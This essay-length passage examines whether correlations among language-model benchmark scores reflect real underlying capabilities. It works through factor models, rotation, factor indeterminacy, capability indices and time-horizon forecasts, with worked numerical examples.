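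Suppose models can have five small skills: arithmetic, recalling facts, keeping track of several objects, reading long texts and following formatting instructions. Half of all models have each skill, and having one doesn't change a model's chance of having another. Each of five tests needs four of the skills and leaves out a different one, and a model gets a point for every needed skill it has. A model with only the first three skills scores 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3. A model that lacks only arithmetic scores 4 on the test that doesn't need it and 3 on the others.

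The correlation between two tests is the number of skills they share divided by the square root of the product of the number of skills each uses. Here each test uses four skills and any two tests share three, so every correlation is 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75. In a one-factor model with equal loadings, the correlation between two tests is λ², so λ is √0.75, or about 0.87. The model reproduces all ten correlations exactly, and its factor accounts for 75% of the variance, the same share that Haznitrama and colleagues found in real benchmarks. The first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.75)/5 = 80% of the variance, and each of the other four components accounts for 5%.

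This example includes no general ability. A model's five scores always add up to four times the number of skills it has, so the factor is a count of skills. An instrumentalist can use the count to predict scores, and a realist about the five skills can say what causes the scores, but a realist about the general factor would be wrong.

The correlation can be just as high with many more than five skills. If there are 1,000 skills and each test uses a random 750, two tests share about 562 and again correlate at 0.75. The correlation is high only if each test uses most of the skills, since tests that each used a random tenth of them would correlate at only 0.1. Assuming that tests use most of the skills is a strong assumption about human abilities, but it is more plausible for language models because nearly every benchmark requires a model to read English, follow instructions and put its answer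 in the right format.

Correlations alone can't separate Thomson's account from Spearman's, but an intervention could. Teaching a model arithmetic would raise four of the five scores by a point and leave the other unchanged, whereas improving a general ability would raise all five. These factor analyses compared existing models and included no such experiment.

Thomson's account also implies that very narrow tests should correlate weakly with everything else. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three such tests from neuropsychology. Scores on one, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with the average score on standard benchmarks. Thomson would predict this, but the researchers tested at most ten models, so the true correlation could easily be 0.6. A defender of general ability could also reply that the models' trouble reading images masked it, since the same models did better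 on text versions of the tests.

### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation for human intelligence, which they called mutualism. In their account, abilities start out unrelated but help one another develop. In a language model, learning to program might make it easier to learn mathematics, and vice versa.

A simplified version with two abilities shows how this produces a correlation. Let K₁ and K₂ be the levels that programming and mathematics would reach on their own, and suppose that each ability gains half of the other's final level:

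x₁ = K₁ + 0.5x₂

x₂ = K₂ + 0.5x₁

Solving the two equations shows that x₁ is proportional to K₁ + 0.5K₂ and x₂ to K₂ + 0.5K₁. If K₁ and K₂ vary equally across models and are unrelated, the final abilities correlate at 1/1.25 = 0.8. The correlation would be zero if neither ability helped the other. A larger set of abilities that all help one another would yield a general factor.

Mutualism and a general ability lead to different predictions about training. If abilities become correlated by helping each other develop, scores across many models should correlate less early in training than they do across the same models at the end. If a general ability was there from early on, the correlations should be too. This is hard to test because models near the start of training score close to chance on most benchmarks, and scores at chance don't correlate under either explanation. A second test would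 be to train some models on almost no mathematical text but as much code as the others. Under mutualism, these models should be worse at programming as well as mathematics.

The factor analyses include neither test. Krakauer tracked correlations across successive releases, which are different models, rather than across the training of a single model.

### Training compute

Developers train some models with far more compute (arithmetic operations) than others. Compute grows with the number of parameters in a model and the amount of text used to train it. If more compute improves every skill separately, benchmark scores will be correlated across models even if the skills have nothing else in common.

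Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's sample. The number of parameters correlated with the factor at 0.54, which corresponds to 29% of its variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* contains the most direct test of whether size explains the correlations between tasks, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after adjusting for the number of parameters. Models of the same size therefore still tend to do well or badly on many tasks at once.

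The thesis nevertheless concludes that a general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. Its ordinary factor model produced a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, while its preferred model, which includes size, produced three substantial factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. But the preferred model also transforms the scores to allow for floors and ceilings. A version with the transformation but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so including size did not break up the dominant factor.

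Treating compute as a rival explanation to general ability is also a problem, because compute may create that ability. If it does, adjusting for compute removes part of what the analyst is looking for, and a fall in the correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 does not mean that a quarter of it was spurious. A better test is whether size improves scores only through the general factor. If so, the gain on each benchmark should be proportional to that benchmark's loading on the factor.

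Hardy and colleagues' estimates come close to this. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units. It changed five of the six benchmark factors by between −0.08 and 0.13, but raised the one for MMLU-Pro, which tests a lot of factual knowledge, by a further 0.52. So most of the effect of size is through the general factor, with an additional effect on knowledge. This counts against the idea that size improves each skill at its own unrelated rate, but it is compatible with Thomson's account, since a larger model could have more of the small skills that all the tests require.

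Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. Models of equal size may have been trained on very different amounts of text, which could explain some of the remaining 0.48. Burnell and colleagues found no clear relationship between the amount of training text and any factor, but their figures ranged only from 180 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Krakauer adjusted for release date, a rough proxy for compute and everything else that has improved, and the first component fell from 90% to 77%. Developers of leading commercial models rarely publish the models' sizes, so outsiders can't adjust for size in the models that matter most.

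### Overlapping training data

Krakauer points out that developers train nearly all language models on overlapping collections of internet text, which could produce correlations without any shared mechanism. But text used equally in training every model can't explain why some models score higher than others. To explain the correlations, the training data must differ between models in a way that affects many benchmarks together. For example, one developer may have cleaner text on every subject, or may have trained its models on material that resembles all the popular benchmarks. Krakauer notes that laboratories do optimise for known benchmarks, which has no close equivalent in research on human intelligence.

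Researchers could separate the effect of good data in many fields from that of a general ability by training a set of models in which the quality of the mathematical, legal and programming text varies independently. If the data explains the correlations between fields, they should largely vanish across these models. If they persist, something else connects the fields. Newly written questions would help with the narrower worry that some models score well only because they practised on the old benchmarks, since those models would lose their advantage.

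Nobody has done this in the factor analyses described here, and most of the analysts could not have. Ilić and Gignac say they lacked information on training data for enough models. The nearest evidence is indirect. Hardy and colleagues found that a model's contributor accounted for about 9% of the variance in leaderboard scores, and its architecture for about 4%. They attribute the contributor's share to unrecorded differences in data, compute and training methods, whose effects they could not separate.

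### Model families

Factor analysts usually treat each model as a separate case, but many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Suppose a leaderboard has 100 near-copies of a strong base model and 100 of a weak one. The benchmarks on which the strong model does better will all correlate with each other at almost 1. One factor will then account for nearly all the variation in scores, even though the 200 entries provide only a single comparison between two base models.

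The remedy is to keep one model per base and see whether the general factor still appears. Ilić and Gignac partly did this. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates in three ways, which left 2,415, 1,599 or 591, and the results were very similar each time. But their strictest method compared only the models' names and numbers of parameters, so two descendants of one base could both remain if their names differed. The median model in the final sample had 7.24 billion parameters, the size of Mistral 7B, an open model that many people were fine-tuning at the time. The 591 models therefore probably still include many of its descendants.

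The other samples have similar weaknesses. Maimon and colleagues removed models at random rather than by family, so models related to the removed ones usually stayed in. Hardy and colleagues adjusted for contributors when they estimated the effect of size, but not when they compared the six structures. Krakauer's major releases are less likely to be near-copies of one another, but only 19 of them have complete scores.

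## Why scores do not settle which capabilities there are

Some disagreement about factors would remain even if analysts had scores from thousands of unrelated models and knew every correlation exactly, for two mathematical reasons. One is rotation, the replacement of one set of factors by another that fits the same correlations equally well. An analyst therefore can't tell from the correlations whether models differ in general ability and a leaning towards code, or in coding ability and writing ability. The other reason is factor indeterminacy. Even if the analyst has settled on a set of factors and knows all the loadings, different sets of factor values fit the same scores and may rank the models differently.

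### Rotation

With two factors, the equation for a model's score on test j is

x_j = λ_j1 θ₁ + λ_j2 θ₂ + e_j

If the scores are standardized and the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on θ₁ plus the product of their loadings on θ₂.

Suppose a factor analysis of a leaderboard with two coding tests and two writing tests yields two factors, labelled "general ability" and "coding versus writing". All four tests load equally on the first factor. The second raises coding scores and lowers writing scores.

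| | General ability | Coding versus writing | Coding ability | Writing ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each coding test | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Each writing test | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

The two coding tests correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.74, and so do the two writing tests. A coding test and a writing test correlate at 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24.

The last two columns give the same tests' loadings after the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. If each test is a point on a graph, with its two loadings as coordinates, rotating the axes changes the coordinates but doesn't move the points. The coding factor is the sum of the general and contrast factors divided by √2, and the writing factor is their difference divided by √2. Coding tests therefore load (0.7 + 0.5)/√2, or about 0.85, on the coding factor and (0.7 − 0.5)/√2, or about 0.14, on the writing factor. The correlations between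 tests are still 0.74 within each pair and 0.24 across pairs.

The same is true of any number of tests and factors. If Λ is the table of loadings, the factors imply the correlations in ΛΛᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Turning the axes multiplies Λ by an orthogonal matrix T, for which TTᵀ is the identity matrix. The implied correlations are then (ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, the same as before. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) adds that each individual's predicted score stays the same, because the factor values turn with the loadings. For example, a model that is one unit above average in both general ability and the contrast should score 1.2 on coding tests and 0.2 on writing tests. In the other description, it is 1.41 units above average in coding ability and average in writing ability, and its predicted scores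 are the same.

The size of a factor also depends on the axes. The general factor accounts for 49% of the variance in these scores and the contrast for 25%, so the general factor looks dominant. After the axes are turned, coding and writing account for 37% each, and the total stays at 74%.

Rotating the factors by 20 degrees gives loadings of (0.83, 0.23) for coding tests and (0.49, −0.71) for writing tests. These fit equally well, but the factors no longer have obvious names. Analysts can also let the factors correlate. Coding tests then load 0.86 on a coding factor and zero on a writing factor, writing tests load zero on coding and 0.86 on writing, and the two factors correlate at 0.32. An instrumentalist can use whichever description is most convenient, since they all predict the same scores. A realist thinks that at most one of them describes the actual causes, and needs some reason besides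 the scores to choose it.

### Anchor benchmarks

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) analysed 285 models from 170 families on twelve benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard and chose four factors. A standard criterion that balances fit against complexity slightly favoured six, but three of the six were highly correlated.

To fix the axes, they used anchor benchmarks, each assumed by the analyst to depend on only one factor. They chose MATH (mathematics problems), IFEval (following precise instructions), HellaSwag (common sense about everyday situations) and BBH (logical and linguistic puzzles), so the four factors became mathematics, instruction following, common-sense reasoning and logical reasoning.

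They then checked their choice of anchors with two methods that look for a rotation in which most loadings are small. Both methods supported the original anchors, but each also produced an alternative set. One replaced HellaSwag and BBH with ARC (school science questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The other replaced IFEval and BBH with TruthfulQA and MuSR, which tests multistep reasoning about stories. Only MATH is in all three sets. When Cai and colleagues refitted the model with each alternative, the overall pattern of loadings stayed similar, and they concluded that their main findings were robust.

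That is good evidence that the axes had not moved far. It does not help to choose between the sets of anchors, because each set has one anchor per factor and so fixes twelve loadings at zero, the minimum needed to stop four factors from rotating. Cai and colleagues note that constraints of this kind do not affect the fit. The factors' names are less stable than their loadings. The factor anchored by IFEval was also strongly associated with TruthfulQA, so one analyst might call it instruction following and another truthfulness. Cai and colleagues used this factor to compare the Yi-1.5 models with their chat versions and found the chat versions clearly better at following instructions. If TruthfulQA had been the anchor, much the same result could have been reported as a finding about truthfulness.

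Maimon and colleagues acknowledge that their loadings are identifiable only up to rotation, so another rotation could have given the highest loadings to different tasks and produced a different set of skills. They had two language models suggest names for the factors, but the names play no part in the calculations. Symbolic arithmetic and a test of faithful summaries, for example, both loaded on a factor named "precision and fidelity".

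### Factor indeterminacy

An analyst who uses a single factor cannot rotate the axes and can only reverse every sign, which makes no difference. The factor's values can still be uncertain, even if the analyst knows the loadings exactly.

Suppose that θ and all the scores have a variance of 1. The remainder on a test with loading λ then has a variance of 1 − λ². Dividing the test's score by λ gives θ plus noise with a variance of (1 − λ²)/λ². The best way to combine the tests is to average these figures, giving each a weight of λ²/(1 − λ²) so that noisier tests count for less. If S is the sum of the weights, the noise in the average has a variance of 1/S. The squared correlation between the average and θ is therefore

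ρ² = 1/(1 + 1/S) = S/(1 + S)

No weighted sum of the scores predicts θ better. So θ is the sum of a part p, which the scores determine, and a part r, which is uncorrelated with all of them. The variance of p is ρ², and the variance of r is 1 − ρ².

Now replace θ = p + r with θ′ = p − r. The new variable has the same variance as θ. It also has the same correlation with every test, because r has none. If the analyst recalculates the remainders, they are still uncorrelated with each other and with the factor. θ′ therefore meets every requirement of the model as well as θ does. The correlation between the two is

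ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

which is the lowest possible correlation between two admissible versions of the factor. There are infinitely many others. An analyst could even replace r with random numbers of the right variance, generated after the tests were over, and the equation would still hold.

| Tests | Loading of each | S | ρ² | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 31.1 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
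| 3 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 56 | 0.6 | 31.5 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

If the values are normally distributed, two versions that correlate at 0.94 agree about 89% of the time on which of two randomly chosen models is better. At a correlation of 0.26, they agree 58% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. Testing more models doesn't help, because S depends only on the tests.

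A broad factor can therefore be well determined even when narrow ones are not. In the analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on the general factor, so any two versions of it correlate at 0.86 or more. A factor for a narrow skill often has only a few tests with moderate loadings. Maimon and colleagues say that some of their eight skills, including ethical judgment, depend on fewer tasks than the others. Their leaderboard still lists one estimated score per skill for each model.

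The four coding and writing tests have both problems. With several factors, the relevant variance is what all the factors together leave unexplained, which is 0.26 for each of these tests. The lowest possible correlation between two versions of the same factor is 0.77 for the general factor and 0.59 for the contrast. After the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, it is 0.68 for both the coding factor and the writing factor. The choice of axes therefore changes how much indeterminacy each factor has but doesn't remove it.

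Scores can still leave a broad factor poorly determined. Peeters (2026) warns in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* that a factor at the top of a hierarchy is likely to be highly indeterminate, because it has only a few lower factors as indicators. Suppose a general ability affects scores only through six narrower abilities, each with a loading of 0.7 on it. Even if thousands of questions determined the six abilities perfectly, two versions of the general ability that fit the scores equally well could correlate as low as 0.70. Hardy and colleagues' data barely distinguish this structure from one in which the general factor affects scores directly, so the scores are poor evidence even of how well they determine the general factor.

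### The dispute over indeterminacy

According to Peeters, Edwin Wilson first raised the problem in a review of Charles Spearman's 1927 book *The Abilities of Man*. Wilson pointed out that several different constructed variables could serve as Spearman's *g*. He later explained that this is because the model has more unknowns than scores. Ten tests give ten scores for each person, but the model has eleven unknowns, *g* and a remainder for each test.

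Spearman replied in 1929 that adding a single test with no remainder would remove the indeterminacy. If one λ is 1, S is infinite and ρ² is 1. Wilson answered that "we may throw away all our scaffolding" then and identify *g* with that test. Beauducel and Hilger (2014) started from this exchange in *Extending the debate between Spearman and Wilson 1929* and asked how well ordinary estimates of a factor account for the correlations between tests, as the factor itself is meant to do.

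Factor score estimates reproduce the correlations between tests poorly when there are few tests. If three tests each load 0.6 on one factor, they correlate at 0.36, but the usual estimates imply correlations of 0.57 by Beauducel and Hilger's formula. Using one of the three tests in place of the factor reproduces the correlations more accurately, as it does whenever the three loadings are equal and below 0.76. A "coding ability" score calculated from three benchmarks is therefore a different variable from the factor in the analyst's model, although leaderboards may use the same name for both.

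In the 1930s the mathematician Piaggio separated *g* into a determinate and an indeterminate part and showed that the indeterminate part vanishes as the number of tests goes to infinity. Louis Guttman later extended this work to several correlated factors and proposed measuring the indeterminacy by the lowest correlation between versions of the same factor.

The later dispute was about what the alternative versions of a factor are. David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that they only reflect uncertainty. On this view, θ is a random variable, the scores leave a spread of probable values for it, and a statistician can deal with the problem by reporting that spread. Michael Maraun disagreed in the lead article of a 1996 special issue of *Multivariate Behavioral Research*. He argued that the alternatives are different variables that all satisfy the model, so an analyst who asks for "the" factor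 has not specified which variable they mean. The commentators were sharply divided.

Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that analysts should report the spread, but denies that this solves the problem. The best estimate has a variance of ρ², whereas the model gives the factor a variance of 1. Infinitely many other assignments of values also remain possible, and some are both plausible and very different.

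Whether Bartholomew or Maraun is right about AI models depends on whether anything besides the equation determines what θ is. If coding capability is a property of the network, it has one value in each model, and the spread reflects our uncertainty about that value. If "coding capability" only means "whatever satisfies this equation", no single version of θ is the correct one. Bartholomew's position therefore works for a realist who already has a reason to believe the capability exists, but it doesn't provide that reason.

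### Choosing the axes

The oldest method for choosing among rotations is simple structure, in which analysts choose axes so that each test loads strongly on few factors. In the coding and writing example, this favours coding ability and writing ability as the factors. That choice is reasonable if most real capabilities affect only some tests, but analysts would miss the real causes if these were a general ability and a contrast between coding and writing.

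The scores sometimes contain more information than their correlations. Moran and Aragam assume normally distributed factors when they argue that rotation leaves the data unchanged. If two such factors are independent, plotting the models' values on them gives a round cloud with no special direction. If the factors are independent but extreme values are common, the cloud has arms along the true axes, because a model that is extreme on one factor is rarely extreme on the other. Moran and Aragam cite a 2023 proof by Rohe and Zeng that principal components followed by Varimax, a popular rotation towards simple structure, recover the right factors when the distribution has heavy tails of a particular kind.

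AI capabilities probably do not meet these conditions. They would have to be independent, but larger training budgets tend to improve many of them at once. Related models on a leaderboard could also be misleading, since a hundred variants of a base model specialised in code would produce an arm in the cloud of scores even if coding were not a separate capability.

Another approach is to fix the axes in advance. Moran and Aragam describe an early method that makes the first test depend on one factor, the second test on two, and so on. If a coding test comes first in the example, this method gives coding tests loadings of (0.86, 0) and writing tests loadings of (0.28, 0.81), so writing seems to depend partly on coding ability. Putting a writing test first would make coding seem to depend partly on writing ability instead, but the order of the tests should not decide which capability is more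 basic.

In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst specifies which loadings are zero before looking at the data. The analysis is more informative if the analyst specifies more zeros than are needed to fix the axes, because the data can show that the extra zeros are wrong. Moran and Aragam discuss a method that requires at least two anchors for each factor, meaning measures that depend on that factor alone, and can find them from the covariances. For Cai and colleagues' four factors, at least eight of the twelve benchmarks would each have to depend on only one capability, and the data could show that this was false. But passing such a check doesn't rule out other structures. A confirmatory model with correlated coding and writing factors fits the four tests in the example perfectly, and so does the model with general ability and a contrast.

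Peeters points out that, contrary to a common belief, factors are indeterminate in confirmatory models too. This matters even if one only wants to interpret the loadings, since the same loadings are compatible with very different factor values. Methods that force small loadings to be exactly zero make the factors easier to name but less determinate, because they discard information from the tests with those loadings. Peeters prefers to keep all the loadings and then rotate towards simple structure.

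### Adding tests

The most direct way to reduce indeterminacy is to add tests. Each test adds λ²/(1 − λ²) to S, so as long as the loadings don't shrink towards zero, S grows without limit and the lowest correlation approaches 1. Peeters proves this for several factors, provided that their number stays finite and each affects a constant share of the tests. Weak tests are enough if there are many. Ten tests with loadings of 0.87 reduce indeterminacy about as much as 56 with loadings of 0.6 or about 315 with loadings of 0.3.

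Few analysts have hundreds of benchmarks, but a single benchmark can contain hundreds of questions, and analysts could treat each question as a test. However, questions from one benchmark share a format and a style of grading. A thousand of them would let analysts estimate a factor very precisely, but that factor may partly reflect the shared format.

A deeper difficulty is that the new tests must measure the same thing as the old ones. *Extended Tetrad Analysis in Factor Modelling* (2022) mentions earlier work on this problem, which arises when analysts extend a set of tests with variables from different domains. Suppose two firms start from the same three coding tests, each with a loading of 0.6. One adds hundreds of programming-contest problems, and the other adds hundreds of maintenance tasks from large software projects. Both could end up with a well-fixed factor on which the original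 tests still load 0.6. Each firm would call its factor "coding", yet the correlation between the two could be as low as 0.26. The firms can't determine from the original scores which extension is right, because both factors are admissible versions of the one they started with. Giving the same models both sets of tests could show that the factors differ, but the firms would still have to decide which one they had meant.

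### Evidence from outside the scores

Interventions, such as ablating part of a network, can provide evidence unavailable from correlations. In the example, one more unit of general ability should raise each of the four scores by 0.7, whereas one more unit of coding ability should raise each coding score by 0.85 and each writing score by 0.14.

A single experiment is not enough to decide between the two pairs of factors. Suppose an intervention raises coding scores by 0.85 and writing scores by 0.14. One added unit of coding ability would produce this change, but so would 0.71 units of general ability combined with 0.71 units of the contrast. Any change in the scores that fits one pair of factors also fits the other. More useful evidence would come from testing whether many different interventions tend to produce the same few patterns of change. If most of them affected coding scores much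 more than writing scores, or the reverse, it would be reasonable to treat coding and writing as the separate capabilities. If most of them raised or lowered all four scores together, general ability would be the better candidate.

Outside evidence can also help with indeterminacy. Researchers might find a quantity inside the models that correlates with each test as the factor should. Those correlations alone would prove little, because a version of the factor made partly from random numbers has them too. But the random part would not help predict results on a new test. If the internal quantity predicted those results better than the old scores did, researchers would have reason to think it contained some of the part of θ that the old scores miss.

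### What realists can still say

Neither limit shows that capabilities are unreal. Different sets of axes can describe the same real differences between models, just as maps with different grids can describe the same town. Rotating the axes doesn't change the number of factors, the total variance they explain or the scores they predict. Realists can therefore claim that models really differ in about two ways, or four, while admitting that the scores don't show how to divide those differences into separate capabilities. This claim is weaker than saying that "reasoning" or "coding" names one of the causes of the scores.

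Peeters defends a "pragmatist-realist" view. When the factor model adequately describes how the data arose and the estimated factors work well, Peeters thinks we are justified in believing in the latent entity, even if no ordinary word describes it. Peeters also warns that naming a factor neither explains it nor establishes that it exists. The condition about how the data arose is the weak point, because a good fit doesn't establish that it holds. The many small skills that Thomson proposed would produce a good fit too.

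Even when test scores determine the value of a latent factor, θ, almost exactly, they don't establish that θ is a real capability. As the number of tests grows, the best estimate of θ converges on θ itself, until θ is in effect a weighted sum of the scores. The realist and the instrumentalist then assign every model the same number and disagree only about whether that number measures a cause of the scores.

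## Predicting performance from a few latent numbers

If a model's latent value is more than a record of past scores, it should help predict scores other than those used to estimate it. Instrumentalists want such predictions too. Scores on new questions from a familiar benchmark are generally the easiest to predict, followed by scores on benchmarks the model has not been run on, then the scores of new models, and finally performance on real work.

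### Filling in a missing score

Analysts start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most of the cells are empty because nobody tests every model on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the cells.

Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI gives each model a single number. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

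σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

C_m is the model's capability and replaces θ. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a model whose capability equals D_b should score 50%. The slope α_b acts as a loading. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every predicted score between 0 and 100%.

A computer program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the scores they imply are as close as possible to the known ones. The analyst then uses the same equation to predict the missing scores.

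Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the same difficulty, 145.4, for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. Suppose a new model scores 72% on ARC-AGI. The curve reaches 72% at z = 0.94, so the model's capability is 0.94/0.21 = 4.5 points above the difficulty, or about 150. Its expected score on WeirdML is σ(0.08 × 4.5), or 59%. A single score is a weak basis for a prediction, and Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

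To use several latent values per model, an analyst replaces C_m with a weighted sum of them, with weights that differ by benchmark. A high value for mathematics then raises a model's predicted score on benchmarks that give mathematics a large weight.

The method can't predict scores on a benchmark that no model has taken, because such a benchmark has no estimated difficulty or slope. A few results may not help much if nearly every model fails. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. In studies of this kind, a "new" benchmark is usually one that other models have already taken.

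### New questions and new benchmarks

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* tested 65 models on the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. The study repeatedly set aside ten models at random and used the other 55 to estimate each question's difficulty and loadings. It then estimated three latent values for each of the ten models from a few of that model's answers, and used those values to predict the model's scores on other questions.

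Predicting a model's performance on new questions from the same task was fairly easy. After 16 answers, the predictions were off by 5.5 percentage points on average. A version with one latent value did about as well, at 5.4 points. Averaging the model's 16 answers and adjusting the result towards the other models' average gave an error of 8.5 points.

The researchers predicted the model's scores on 112 tasks without seeing any of its answers to them. The average error was below 7 points after 16 well-chosen questions from other tasks and below 6 after 128. When the researchers chose all the questions in advance, three latent values did no better than one with fewer than about 32 answers. With 1,024 answers, the best method was a regression that predicted each task's score directly from the answers, without latent abilities. So the latent values were most useful when data were scarce. Most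 of the tasks were short and had clear correct answers.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* adds a harder test, in which the models it predicts are also stronger than those used for fitting. The thesis leaves out each of its 19 tasks in turn and estimates five capabilities for each model from the other 18. It uses the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to learn how scores on it depend on the capabilities, then predicts the top 20%. The table shows the average squared error on a transformed scale, where lower is better.

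| Predictor | Error on all 19 tasks | Error without "temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Five latent capabilities, with model size as an influence on them | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Five principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The thesis concludes that its latent capabilities generalise better than principal components. They had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error is far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of that difference comes from one task, "temporal sequences", which all three methods predicted badly. The evidence that either method predicts better than size alone is much stronger.

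### New models

Developers have long used scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the compute used in training. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into performance, so a formula for one family often fits another badly. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced compute with three principal components of the models' scores on eight standard benchmarks. Their formula for accuracy on some other task is

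accuracy ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + a)

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the components, and the weights β and the constant a belong to the task.

Ruan and colleagues estimated the weights from 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, a small open model, and predicted the accuracy of 30 models trained with more. They chose tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, on which earlier researchers had seen accuracy jump as models grew. The components predicted where accuracy would rise, and did so much better than training compute. Using only weaker models, they also accurately predicted GPT-4's overall scores on two benchmarks for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

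The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 so that they could not adjust them later. By September they had collected 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the formulas predicted these models' performance well too. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, but the researchers still had to test each new model on the standard benchmarks before applying the formulas, so they were predicting some of a model's scores from its other scores.

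Predicting an untested model's performance also requires a link between capability and something known in advance. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a model family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). Cai and colleagues use a similar link. They give each family its own latent abilities, add the effects of a model's size and amount of training text, and calculate a range within which an untested model's score should fall.

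Epoch AI's index currently combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and doesn't use compute or release dates. It gives a range of plausible values for each model, and its scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and describes it as designed to capture "a broad, underlying capability". But a model's value can change when Epoch AI adds results for other models. A realist can regard the new value as a better estimate of the same capability, while an instrumentalist can regard it as a new summary of a larger set of results.

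The published evidence for the index mostly concerns how well its equation fits existing scores. In Ho and colleagues' version, the equation accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The capabilities and difficulties were estimated partly from those same scores, so these figures don't measure how well the equation predicts unseen results. The errors also varied by developer. Claude models did better than the equation implied on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images and where Gemini models did better than expected. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise their models for different things.

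### Time horizons and real work

Time horizons are another way to describe a model with very few numbers. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced them at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. The chance of success on a task that takes people time t is

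σ(β_m(log h_m − log t))

where h_m is the model's horizon and β_m says how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Human working time takes the place of the difficulty D_b. This gives time horizons an advantage over the other methods, because an analyst can time people on a new task and predict a model's chance of success before any model has tried it.

Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability values predict these horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models that had both, then predicted the rest with an R² of 0.85. Predictions from individual benchmarks with enough data had a median R² of 0.62. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, were worse than guessing the average horizon, even though METR's tasks are largely about software. These comparisons involve few models.

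Forecasts of future horizons have been less reliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days from 2019 to 2025. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so at that rate it would have reached about nine hours by November 2026. That month, METR published a study of capabilities relevant to AI research and development, which used a new set of harder tasks. It reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Ho and colleagues' estimates came closer. They found that the best models were gaining 0.55 capability units a year, which would multiply the horizon by 7.6 each year and take it from one hour to about 30 over the same period. But Ho and colleagues had already seen the first months of that period, and the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks.

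Even an accurate horizon may be a poor guide to real work. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most jobs, which involve dealing with other people and have goals that a program can't score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do half of the 27-hour projects in an office. None of these studies estimates how far off a prediction about real work is likely to be.

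### From successful prediction to a real capability

Realists can argue that these successes would be an extraordinary coincidence if the latent values corresponded to nothing in the models. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about science in 1975, writing that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. Ruan and colleagues' formulas worked for models that developers had not yet released. If S₁ were only a convenient average of old scores, the realist argues, we would have no reason to expect it to predict how well those models unscramble words.

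The argument is good against the view that correlations between scores are accidental. It is weaker as an argument for a particular capability, because the correlations could have an explanation other than coincidence or a single inner cause. In the earlier example of five unrelated skills and five tests that each need four of them, the sum of a model's scores on any four tests correlates at 0.83 with its score on the fifth. Because the tests share skills, an analyst could use the sum to make good predictions for new models and new tests of this kind, even though no general ability exists.

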